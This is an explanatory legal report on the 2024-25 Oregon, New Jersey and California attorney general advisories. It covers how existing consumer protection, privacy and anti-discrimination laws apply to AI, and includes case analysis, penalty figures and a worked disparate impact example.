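# State Attorney General Advisories on How Existing Law Applies to AI: California, Oregon and New Jersey

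## What the advisories are and what legal force they have

Between 24 December 2024 and 13 January 2025, the attorneys general of Oregon, New Jersey and California published four documents about artificial intelligence (AI). A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, with power to investigate and sue companies that break state law. Each office explained how it interprets its state's existing statutes, most of which were written without AI in mind, and concluded that they also apply to AI. California's two documents also cover some AI-specific laws that took effect on 1 January 2025.

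An advisory, also called guidance, is a published statement of how an attorney general's office interprets existing law. It creates no new duties, so a company can violate only the statutes and rules that the advisory interprets. If the company contests an alleged violation, a court decides whether one occurred.

### The office and its powers

The Oregon Department of Justice's *"DOJ and Me" Toolkit* describes the state's attorney general as its chief law officer, who is elected to a four-year term and heads a department that serves as the state government's law firm. Voters also elect the attorneys general of California and Massachusetts, while New Jersey's governor appoints that state's. For a company that sells or uses AI, enforcement is the most important part of an attorney general's job.

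An attorney general's office that suspects a violation can send the company an investigative demand, a written order to hand over documents, answer questions or give testimony. The office can do this before filing a lawsuit, though the company may ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. If the evidence supports a case, the office can bring a civil suit seeking an injunction (a court order to stop), repayment to customers and civil penalties. The penalties are set per violation: up to $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law, $5,000 under the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, and $25,000 for a willful violation of Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. A practice that affects thousands of customers can produce thousands of violations, so the total can be very large.

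Many investigations end in a settlement, where the company promises to change its conduct and often pays money, usually without admitting fault. Before suing under Oregon's statute, the attorney general's office must normally notify the company and give it ten days to offer to settle through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise filed with a court. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and no judge rules on whether the office read the statute correctly. An attorney general's interpretation can therefore influence what companies do for years before any court rules on it.

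### The two kinds of law behind the advisories

An unfair and deceptive practices law bans misleading or unfair business conduct. Legislatures worded these laws broadly so that they would not have to pass a new statute for each new swindle. In 1983, the highest court of Massachusetts described that state's version as a set of guidelines intended "to grow and change with the times". California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act, so breaking almost any other law can also count as unfair competition. Oregon's act relies more on a long list of specific practices, such as misstating what a product can do, but it also bans unconscionable tactics. Broad wording lets an attorney general's office apply a decades-old statute to a chatbot, but it also makes the result harder to predict. The law firm Orrick, in *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial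 Intelligence Guidance* (2024), called the key terms "loosely defined".

The New Jersey Law Against Discrimination (LAD) is the state's civil rights statute, covering employment, housing, public accommodations, credit and contracting. Discrimination law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, and the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) gives an example of each. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a landlord runs a screening algorithm only on Black applicants. It is usually deliberate, but a policy that discriminates on its face qualifies even if the landlord meant no harm.

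Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face causes unjustified harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Suppose a store uses facial recognition to keep out former shoplifters, and the software wrongly flags customers in religious headwear more often than other customers. The store has a defense if the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. That defense fails if a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that does less harm to the group, would achieve the same interest. Much of the worry about AI concerns disparate impact, because software that learns from past records can reproduce the skew in those records without anyone choosing to.

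### From Washington to the states

The approach began with federal agencies. In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection …* (2024), dated 4 April, nine federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, declared that their existing powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The statement listed what each agency already enforced and created no new powers. One example it gave was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's position that a lender cannot excuse a violation by citing the complexity of its credit model.

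Massachusetts followed on 16 April 2024, according to the National Consumer Law Center's copy of the press release (NCLC, 2024). Orrick counted this as the first time a state attorney general had given businesses guidance on AI. The Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection, Civil Rights …* covers the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws, and adds that state attorneys general can enforce certain federal statutes. Attorney General Andrea Campbell gave the example of the federal rule that lenders must give rejected applicants accurate and specific reasons, even when an AI model assessed the application.

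Oregon came next, on 24 December 2024, with the Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect …* (2024). Its wording draws on the Massachusetts advisory, in which Campbell had written that the "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability" of AI systems do not take them outside the state's consumer statute. Ellen Rosenblum, then Oregon's attorney general, wrote that their "novelty or complexity" does not exempt them from Oregon's statute. New Jersey announced its guidance on 9 January 2025, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on 13 January, one for businesses in general and one for health care.

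All four documents appeared in the last month of the Biden administration. WilmerHale's *California AG Issues AI Advisories* (2025) said Bonta's message would be familiar from the federal joint statement, and Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) predicted that states would step in as the incoming Trump administration rolled back federal AI policy. The expected rollback may explain some of the timing, but not all of it. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025), a task force under the state's governor had already recommended guidance on AI and bias. Rosenblum was also days from leaving office.

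### Readers and definitions

The offices wrote for somewhat different readers. Campbell addressed developers, suppliers and users of AI. Rosenblum wrote to companies, in a conversational tone ("think again!"), and covered both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their own businesses. New Jersey's guidance concerns employers, landlords, shops, lenders and others whom the LAD covers. Most of them deploy tools that somebody else built, but the guidance also urges vendors to test their products. According to a summary by CSAC, the association of California's counties, Bonta's general advisory sets out obligations for businesses and developers. His health advisory is for health care entities.

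They also define AI differently. Campbell's office conceded that there is "no settled definition" and borrowed one from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which defined it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but its definition came from a federal statute that is still in force. The federal agencies had used the broader term "automated systems", which covers any software or algorithms that automate workflows or help people make decisions.

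New Jersey's guidance defines the tools it covers by what they do. It applies to any "automated decision-making tool", meaning any technology that automates all or part of a human decision. That includes generative AI, decision trees and traditional statistical tools, which can be as simple as a scoring formula. This definition fits the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD). The office reads the LAD as drawing "no distinctions based on the mechanism of discrimination", so under that reading it doesn't matter whether a tool counts as intelligent.

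The nearest reference point for defining AI in California is AB 2885, a statute in force since 1 January 2025. It defines AI as an engineered or automated system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

Oregon's description of AI is unusual. In a footnote, Rosenblum's office wrote that it was not defining AI precisely and was using the term for new products that pass the Turing test. A machine passes that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if its behavior is indistinguishable from a human's. Chatbots arguably qualify, but the guidance also discusses software that screens lease applications, approves mortgages and sets hotel prices during an emergency, none of which needs to imitate a person. Taken literally, the footnote would exclude several of the office's own examples. This slip has little legal effect,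 since a false claim about a product breaks Oregon's trade practices law whatever the product is. It could still mislead a business owner trying to work out whether the guidance covers her pricing software.

### Where an advisory ranks

A statute is binding because a legislature enacted it. An adopted rule is also binding, within the limits of the statute that authorizes it, and an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comment before adopting one. A court ruling decides a dispute between parties, and when an appellate court interprets a statute, the courts below it must follow that interpretation. A formal attorney general opinion answers a legal question from an official such as a governor or legislator. Courts tend to give these opinions weight but are not bound by them.

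An advisory has less legal force than any of these. The office chooses the subject, needs no request, and doesn't have to take public comment first. A judge may find an advisory's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. California's Supreme Court held in *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, including how carefully the agency reasoned and how consistently it has held its view.

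The difference between a rule and an advisory matters in Oregon. The list in the state's trade practices act includes a catch-all for other unfair or deceptive conduct, but the attorney general can sue under that clause only after adopting a rule that declares the conduct unfair or deceptive, and guidance is not enough. For each AI practice it wants to stop, the office needs a specific item on the list, a ban elsewhere in the act, or a new rule.

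The documents' disclaimers are consistent with this low rank. New Jersey's is the most thorough. In its first footnote, the office wrote that the guidance imposes no "new or additional requirements" beyond the LAD, establishes no rights or obligations for anyone, and will not substitute for the LAD in enforcement. The office also declined to prejudge any particular use of a tool. The language closely follows New Jersey's administrative procedure statute, which forbids agencies to impose new requirements through guidance documents or to enforce such documents in place of the law. The footnote therefore keeps the document within what the agency may lawfully publish without rulemaking.

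Oregon's disclaimer is looser. The office said in a closing note that its legal staff had prepared the guidance to help businesses, and that it was not legal advice for any specific situation. Rosenblum also warned that the guidance does not cover every obligation, and Bonta's office likewise said that its account of California law is not exhaustive. Companies therefore cannot treat a law's absence from either advisory as permission.

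The legal weight of each statement in an advisory depends on the authority behind it. The Massachusetts attorney general's office stated flatly that certain acts are unfair or deceptive, and tied nearly every item on its list to a state regulation already in force. Oregon's office mostly wrote that a business "may violate" the statute. New Jersey's office based its test for disparate impact partly on court decisions and partly on a rule that its Division on Civil Rights had only proposed at that point and adopted later. The office cited only the proposed rule for its statement that a company's bias testing may count as evidence when a court considers less discriminatory alternatives, so in January 2025 that statement was partly a prediction of what the law would be.

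Readers outside government have sometimes missed these distinctions. An entry in AGORA's AI policy database, *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, lists the advisory as "enacted" by the state. Orrick called the Massachusetts document an "advisory opinion", which suggests a formal answer to an official's question, but the document was neither such an answer nor legislation.

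### What an advisory can still do

The most concrete effect of the advisories is to put companies on notice. In Massachusetts, a court can impose civil penalties under the consumer protection statute if a company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unlawful, and Oregon defines a willful violation in much the same words. A published warning that the statute covers AI makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know. Campbell seems to have had this in mind. She called her advisory "an important notice" and said her office intended to enforce the laws accordingly, in a statement that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz quoted in *Massachusetts AG Issues Advisory on Artificial Intelligence*.

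Companies can also learn from advisories where an attorney general's office may look next. On the day of release, Bonta said California "is not the wild west", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025). McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) took the documents as evidence of Bonta's "willingness to push the limits" of existing law. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress risk, but their warnings are also part of how guidance works, because a company that hears them may change a product before any investigation begins. Advisories are also meant for consumers. New Jersey's guidance ends with a web address and telephone number for discrimination complaints, which are one way cases start.

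The advisories do not bind later attorneys general, who can withdraw or ignore them without asking the legislature. Two of the three states now have a different attorney general. Dan Rayfield succeeded Rosenblum in Oregon. In November 2026 he announced a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Jennifer Davenport now holds the New Jersey post that Matthew Platkin held in January 2025, according to Insider NJ's *AG Davenport Fights Trump Threats to Accurate 2030 Census* (2026). Bonta remains in California, where he won another term on 3 November 2026, according to Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). Campbell remains in Massachusetts, where voters kept every statewide officer in the same election, according to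 NewBostonPost's *Massachusetts Democrats Sweep Statewide Office Races* (2026).

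## The case that consumer protection and privacy law already cover AI

The attorneys general of California and Oregon both start from the premise that their consumer statutes ban false claims, hidden defects and unfair tactics in trade, with no exception for software. If a company misleads a customer, it makes no legal difference whether it did so through a salesman, a brochure or a chatbot. This is the strongest part of the argument because it requires only the ordinary meaning of the statutes. The offices rely more on their own inferences when they discuss companies that merely supplied the AI or that reuse personal data they already hold.

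### The Unfair Competition Law's three prongs

A practice violates California's Unfair Competition Law if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Lawyers call these the law's three prongs.

The unlawful prong lets the attorney general borrow other laws, so that a company's breach of a privacy or licensing statute becomes "independently actionable" and carries a second set of penalties. For this rule, Bonta's office relied on the Supreme Court of California's *Farmers Ins. Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), in which the state had sued insurers for refusing drivers a discount that voters had approved. The court took its sentence about borrowing from the attorney general's own brief, and California courts have since treated it as settled law. But the court ruled against the state, holding that the dispute had to go to the Insurance Commissioner before a judge could hear it. A suit over an algorithm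 that sets insurance premiums could be delayed in the same way.

A practice violates the fraudulent prong if it is likely to deceive the public. The California Court of Appeal held in *People v. Toomey* (1984) that when the state sues, it doesn't have to prove that any customer relied on the claim or lost money. The False Advertising Law, a companion statute, bans statements that a seller knows, or would know with reasonable care, to be untrue or misleading.

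Bonta's office wrote that a company may break the law by advertising a capability its AI lacks, or by claiming without basis that a system is accurate, unbiased or better than a human. These examples apply the text of the False Advertising Law to a new product. The office also objected to companies passing off human work as AI or AI's work as human. That objection is an inference from the general test. Customers often care who does the work, especially if strangers will read their private messages, but a court would still have to find that the concealment was likely to mislead them.

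Some of what the office wrote about deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice) restates other statutes. California already banned the commercial use of a person's likeness without consent and made it a crime to impersonate a real person online to harm or defraud somebody. The office went further when it wrote that failing to disclose that AI had created a piece of media would likely be deceptive in many contexts. No general duty to label such media was in force in January 2025, so that statement is the office's own view. It is convincing for a fake testimonial but much less so for a retouched photograph of a sofa.

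The unfair prong is the least predictable. Bonta's office wrote that a use of AI may be unfair if its harms outweigh its utility, or if it offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive. Those tests come from the state's intermediate appellate courts. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), a dispute between competing phone sellers, California's Supreme Court called such definitions "too amorphous", and it has not since settled which test applies in consumer cases.

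### Suppliers and pricing software

A company that develops AI often doesn't deal directly with the people its product misleads. Bonta's office, citing *Toomey*, wrote that a business may be liable for supplying AI if it knows, or should have known, that someone will use the AI to violate the law.

Bill Toomey sold packages of discount coupons for Reno casinos, mostly for $25 to $30, and said they were worth hundreds of dollars. Buyers learned too late that some betting coupons worked only if they matched them with their own cash, and that they could redeem the free slot-machine coupons only once an hour. Toomey also sold packages wholesale to independent distributors. The California Court of Appeal held him responsible for the distributors' misleading sales as well as his own company's, because he supplied the coupons, discussed the sales pitches and collected receipts. The court explained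 that a business relationship alone does not make someone liable for another's unfair competition, but it quoted an earlier decision under which a person who "knowingly aids and abets fraud", or supplies what is needed to commit it, is as liable as whoever makes the false claim.

Bonta's advisory goes beyond the case it cites by dropping the word "knowingly" and including suppliers who should have known. The False Advertising Law does have a should-have-known standard, but that standard concerns whether a seller's own statement is true.

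Two later decisions make the extension harder to defend. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a man sued Visa because foreign lotteries that mailed offers to Californians accepted its cards. The California Court of Appeal ruled for Visa, holding that liability required participation in the unlawful practice and "unbridled control" over it. *In re Firearm Cases* (2005) rejected a claim under the same statute. A third case favors the state: the Court of Appeal held a tax-preparation company liable for its franchisees' conduct because they acted as its agents. The quoted passage and the accounts of the other two cases come from the law firm Severson & Werson. A developer that licenses a general-purpose model to thousands of firms looks more like Visa than like Toomey, while one that writes its customers' sales scripts and takes a share of each sale is much closer to Toomey.

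Bonta's office also warned that using AI systems to set prices may violate state law even if the harm to competition is inadvertent. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, bans combinations that restrain trade. Courts can judge many such combinations by their effects, which supports the office's view that a company need not intend the harm. But the act still requires an agreement between at least two parties, so a shop does not violate it merely because its own software matches a rival's price. The act is harder to apply when rivals all give their data to one pricing service and follow its recommendations, since each can deny having agreed to anything with the others.

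### Oregon's list of unlawful practices

Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act leaves less room for interpretation. The attorney general can't use the act's catch-all clause without first adopting a rule, so the Oregon Department of Justice, which cited no court decisions, tied each of its examples to a specific provision.

Most of the examples fit their provisions well. A seller who uses an AI-written email to announce a "flash sale" when the same discount runs all year makes a false statement about a price reduction, which the act explicitly bans. Fake reviews and faked celebrity endorsements misrepresent a product's approval or sponsorship. A robocaller who uses an AI voice to hide who is calling and why violates telephone rules that the act incorporates. A hotel that charges an unconscionably excessive price during a declared emergency breaks the price-gouging law even if software chose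 the price, because the ban applies to the price, however it was set.

Applying the law to a chatbot that poses as a human takes more interpretation. The department placed this conduct under the ban on claiming characteristics that goods or services don't have, which is a reasonable inference, though the list doesn't mention bots. Since July 2019, a California statute has specifically banned using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

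The Oregon Department of Justice makes its most ambitious claim about defects. The act requires a seller to disclose any known material defect when it delivers a product. The department says a developer or deployer may violate that duty by failing to warn purchasers and users that its product often produces falsehoods, if it knows this or "has reason to know" it. Developers know that their language models make confident errors, so on this reading nearly every company that sells a chatbot to consumers has to warn them.

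Two steps in that reasoning are the department's own. First, it treats regular falsehoods as a defect, even though it had just described AI output as inherently less certain than that of older software. Second, it uses the phrase "reason to know," while the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 646* applies the duty only to a "known" defect. The department's phrase is closer to the act's definition of a willful violation, which determines whether a court can impose penalties. The difference would hardly help a large developer that measures its own models' error rates, but it could decide a case against a small business that installed someone else's bot.

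The guidance also doesn't mention that the act covers only goods and services that people may obtain primarily for personal, family or household purposes, plus those that a company sells through certain telephone solicitations. Many AI products are for businesses only. The act also excludes insurance, and the attorney general can't pursue a state-regulated lender over a loan unless the state's financial regulator asks.

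Customers can also sue on their own, and Oregon's law offers them more generous remedies than California's two statutes. A customer who loses money through a willful violation of the main list can recover actual damages or $200, whichever is greater, and a court may add punitive damages. Under the California statutes, private plaintiffs can get restitution and an injunction but not damages, according to the California Department of Justice's *Elder Abuse Laws (Civil - Private Actions)*.

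### Privacy law and training data

Companies train AI models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people. California and Oregon had general privacy statutes in force before their advisories, and these statutes regulate what a company does with personal data, whatever technology it uses.

The Oregon Consumer Privacy Act applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Oregon consumers a year, or of 25,000 if they earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling that data. It does not protect people as employees or job applicants, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Businesses*.

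Several statements in the Oregon guidance restate this act. A company needs consent before it processes sensitive data, which includes information on health, religion and immigration status, and training a model counts as processing. Consumers can opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, education or lending. If a consumer withdraws consent, the company must stop processing the data as soon as practicable and within 15 days. Neither the act nor the guidance explains what this means for a model already trained on the data. Removing a chat's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the stored chat.

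The Oregon Department of Justice's 2024 guidance goes further than the state's privacy statute on the reuse of old data. The department wrote that developers cannot legitimize such reuse by quietly rewriting their privacy notices, and that they need affirmative consent for "any new or secondary uses". The statute, as published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires consent only for purposes that are not "reasonably necessary for and compatible with" those the company originally specified. A company could argue that using support chats to build a better support tool is compatible with providing support. In its FAQs, the department stays closer to the statute, repeating the compatibility test and telling companies with new plans for old data that they "may need" consent. But the FAQs also refer businesses with questions about generative AI to the 2024 guidance.

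The act also requires a data protection assessment, a written weighing of risks and benefits, before any processing that presents a heightened risk of harm. The department inferred that feeding consumer data into AI models "likely" meets that standard. If so, most companies that the act covers would need an assessment before training a model on their customers' data.

California's Consumer Privacy Act similarly requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Bonta's office applied this rule to AI, so the argument about compatibility arises in both California and Oregon. Unlike Oregon's act, California's protects employees and job applicants. It generally lets adults limit a company's use of their sensitive information,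 whereas Oregon's requires the company to get consent first. California's privacy agency adopted rules on opting out of automated decisions only after the advisories came out.

Oregon's guidance left open whether a trained model can itself contain personal information. A developer could argue that a model is a very large set of numbers, and that those numbers are not personal information even if the model can output somebody's phone number. California addressed this with AB 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, which amended the state's privacy act so that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Rights to deletion and correction can therefore apply to the model as well as to the training files, although the amendment does not specify how to delete one person's information from a model. Bonta's office described the amendment as confirming that the act applies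 to such systems, but the legislature's decision to pass it suggests that the point was open to dispute.

### One chatbot under both states' laws

Suppose a software firm runs online support desks for shops. It trains a chatbot on years of support chats and sells it to 400 shops in each state, advertising it as "error-free". The firm has always told shoppers on its website that it uses their chats only to answer their questions. Once installed, the chatbot starts inventing features that the shops' products don't have.

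The slogan clearly violates California's False Advertising Law, because "error-free" is a specific claim that anyone can test and a firm that builds chatbots should know it is false. It therefore also violates the unlawful and fraudulent prongs of the Unfair Competition Law. The state can sue even though the buyers are businesses. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation under each statute, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. Courts count one violation for each customer who received the false claim, no matter how many falsehoods the seller told that customer, and under *Toomey* they can add the two penalties together. The maximum for 400 shops is therefore $2 million. A court may order far less. The trial judge in *Toomey* found at least 150,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1 for each.

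In Oregon the same slogan may fall outside the trade practices act. Few people would obtain a customer-support bot for shops for household purposes, so neither the ban on claiming false characteristics nor the duty to disclose defects clearly applies unless the firm sold the bot through a covered telephone solicitation. But if a shop's bot gives a shopper false information, such as that a kettle switches itself off, the shop has misrepresented a household product. It faces a penalty of up to $25,000 if it knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. The Oregon Department of Justice wrote that developers may also be liable to such downstream consumers in some circumstances, but it cited no authority for this.

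The old chats create problems in both states. Shoppers wrote to the support desk about their orders, and the firm used their messages to build a product for sale. That is hard to call a compatible purpose, especially since the firm's own notice ruled it out. The firm could not argue that it only handled the chats for the shops, because it chose this use itself. If it is large enough for Oregon's privacy act to apply, it needed the shoppers' consent, and a new notice would not fix its past use of the chats without that consent. Since January 2026, the attorney general, who alone enforces the act, has not had to give companies a chance to fix violations before taking action.

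Oregon's trade practices act covers even firms too small for the state's privacy act. It bans any business from using consumers' information in a way that is materially inconsistent with what it published on its website. The maximum penalty for a willful breach is more than three times the privacy act's maximum. If a firm meets the size thresholds in California's privacy act and its bot can repeat a shopper's address from an old chat, AB 1008 would make the model itself subject to that shopper's deletion request.

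| Statute | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 |
| California False Advertising Law | $2,500 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | $2,663, or $7,988 if intentional or involving children under 16 (adjusted for inflation in January 2025) |
| Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act | $25,000, for willful violations |
| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | $7,500 |

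### California's new AI statutes

Bonta's office also listed AI-specific statutes that the legislature had passed in 2024, several of which require disclosure. AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data by 1 January 2026. SB 942 requires large developers to offer free tools that detect content from their own systems, though the legislature later postponed this requirement to August 2026. AB 2905 requires certain automated calls to disclose that they use an artificial voice, and AB 2355 requires political committees to label advertisements that they made or substantially altered with AI.

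Other California laws protect people's likenesses. AB 2602 voids certain contract terms that let a company replace a performer with a digital replica, if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer wasn't represented by a lawyer or union. AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers, with damages of at least $10,000. AB 1831 and SB 1381 extended the law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. SB 926 made it a crime to distribute certain sexual deepfakes of real people, and SB 981 requires social media platforms to let victims report them. SB 1120 regulates health insurers' use of AI.

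Companies soon challenged some of these laws. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, and the court refused. In July 2026 California urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

California's laws on election deepfakes did worse in court. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and AB 2839 let people sue those who distributed it. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk reposted, filed the first suit in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked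 the platform law because of Section 230, a federal statute that bars states from treating online services as the publishers of their users' posts. The state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against such services, so the judge did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

The same judge had blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, and on 29 August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. California appealed the decision on AB 2655. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free speech organization, filed briefs supporting the challengers.

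These rulings leave the Unfair Competition Law in place, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But Section 230 overrides any conflicting state law, old or new. If Bonta sued a social network under the Unfair Competition Law over a deepfake a user had posted, the network could raise the same defense that defeated AB 2655.

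## The case that civil rights and health law already cover automated decisions

New Jersey's guidance concerns how companies decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care, whereas consumer protection law mostly concerns what companies tell people. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General reads the Law Against Discrimination (LAD) as covering discrimination by any mechanism, so it concluded that an employer that uses software to reject applicants is as responsible for discrimination as one that rejects them manually.

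The New Jersey attorney general's office quoted *Lehmann v. Toys 'R' Us* (1993) to show that an employer can violate the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD) without meaning to. In that sexual harassment case, the New Jersey Supreme Court described the LAD as "not a fault- or intent-based statute". *Gerety v. Atlantic City Hilton* (2005) is more relevant because the court recognized both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the LAD, although it ruled against the employee. The office cited no New Jersey decision about an algorithm.

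### How bias enters a tool

The office traced biased results to the way companies design, train or deploy a tool. Its fullest example of a design error comes from Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used the algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. It gave each patient a risk score, and those above a high cutoff automatically qualified for a special care program. The developer had trained it on insurance claims, which did not record race, to predict each patient's costs the following year, and treated those costs as a measure of how sick the patient was.

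Black patients had less access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers found this gap by comparing 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Without the bias, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so testing those predictions would not have revealed the bias. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that also predicted health, which removed most of the bias.

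The US tax agency made a similar design choice. Its first audit tool predicted how likely a person was to have misreported taxes and disproportionately selected Black and lower-income people. A redesigned version that predicted the amount of unreported tax selected more people with higher incomes.

Training data can introduce bias too. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid built its database of suspected shoplifters from low-quality images, and that its facial recognition software falsely flagged Black, Latino, Asian and female customers disproportionately often. As an example of bias introduced by deployment, the office cited PredPol, a program that told police where to patrol. In a simulation, researchers assumed officers would find more drug crime wherever the program sent them. Each round of new arrests made the program send more officers to the same neighborhoods.

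This evidence varies in strength. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations, and the PredPol result depends on the researchers' assumption about how police behave. The hospital and tax studies are stronger because they used real records.

### Three routes to liability

An employer can program disparate treatment into a tool. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, settled with the tutoring company iTutorGroup after accusing it of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

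New Jersey's office extended this category to close proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected characteristic. Its example is a landlord who wants immigrant tenants because he expects them to complain less about defects. He screens for applicants who give an individual taxpayer identification number instead of a Social Security number. Only certain immigrants can get the taxpayer number, so he is in effect selecting by national origin. The office did not explain how close a proxy has to be. ZIP codes, for example, correlate with race, but much more loosely than taxpayer numbers do with national origin.

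Apart from disparate impact, a company can violate the LAD by failing to accommodate a person's disability, religion, pregnancy or breastfeeding. For example, an employer might measure typing speed with a program that can't read the special keyboard a disabled applicant uses. Another might discipline an employee because monitoring software flagged the extra breaks she takes to express milk. The employer has a defense if it neither knew nor should have known that the person needed an accommodation, or if providing one would cause undue hardship.

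### The disparate impact test, worked through

The January 2025 guidance stated the disparate impact test but did not explain who has to prove what. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, the part of the attorney general's department that enforces the LAD, explains this in its *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since 15 December 2025. In employment cases, the applicant must first show that a practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for a legitimate business purpose. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same purpose. Both sides need empirical evidence, not just anecdotes.

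Suppose a company uses a résumé screener to choose interviewees for a sales job. All the figures below are invented.

| | Original screener | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men passed, of 600 | 240 (40%) | 228 (38%) |
| Women passed, of 400 | 100 (25%) | 136 (34%) |
| Women's pass rate divided by men's | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Share of those passed who would do the job well | 75% | 72% |

The original screener passes women at 63% of the rate for men. With this many applicants, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a million, so the applicant has strong evidence for her first step. The company responds with a trial in which it hired some people regardless of their scores. Of those the screener would have passed, 75% did the job well, compared with 55% of those it would have rejected. This supports the claim that the scores are job-related.

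The applicant's expert then finds that the screener deducts points for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women who applied. Without that deduction, the pass rates are nearly equal. The company would have to interview 24 more people, and slightly fewer of them would be suitable. A judge would have to decide whether the alternative still achieves the company's purpose, but those small drawbacks would not automatically rule it out.

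New Jersey sets no numerical threshold for the first step. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. New Jersey's rule incorporates those guidelines, but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights says they are not binding. The Division refused requests to specify how large a disparity must be, because people might assume that discrimination below any stated figure is allowed. But a New Jersey appellate court has held that "simple statistical disparities are insufficient", so a small gap may not be enough.

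In housing cases, the landlord must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas in employment cases the rejected applicant must identify one. The Division justified this difference partly by pointing out that landlords know far more than tenants about their own screening methods.

### What business groups objected to

In its first proposal, the Division required a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective". It dropped those words after the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey and the state bar association objected. Under the old wording, the company in the invented example could have won by arguing that the alternative was not equally effective, because 72% is less than 75%.

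Business groups opposed the change. The New Jersey Apartment Association complained that a landlord would now have to prove that no alternative exists, whatever its cost. The New Jersey Civil Justice Institute and two chambers of commerce warned that companies would protect themselves by balancing their numbers by race. They argued that this would violate the principles of the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The Division answered that an alternative must still serve the company's purpose, and that the 2023 decision concerned only admissions.

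The two sides also disagreed about federal precedent. The US Supreme Court used the phrase "equally effective" in *Wards Cove* (1989), but the Division pointed out that Congress later displaced that ruling by statute. Its answer to *Meditz v. City of Newark* (2011) was weaker. In that case, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey described an alternative that would serve the employer's goals "as well as the challenged policy". The Division saw no conflict because the court had not used the words "equally effective", but the two phrases are hard to tell apart. The Division's better argument is that New Jersey courts may interpret the LAD more broadly than federal law.

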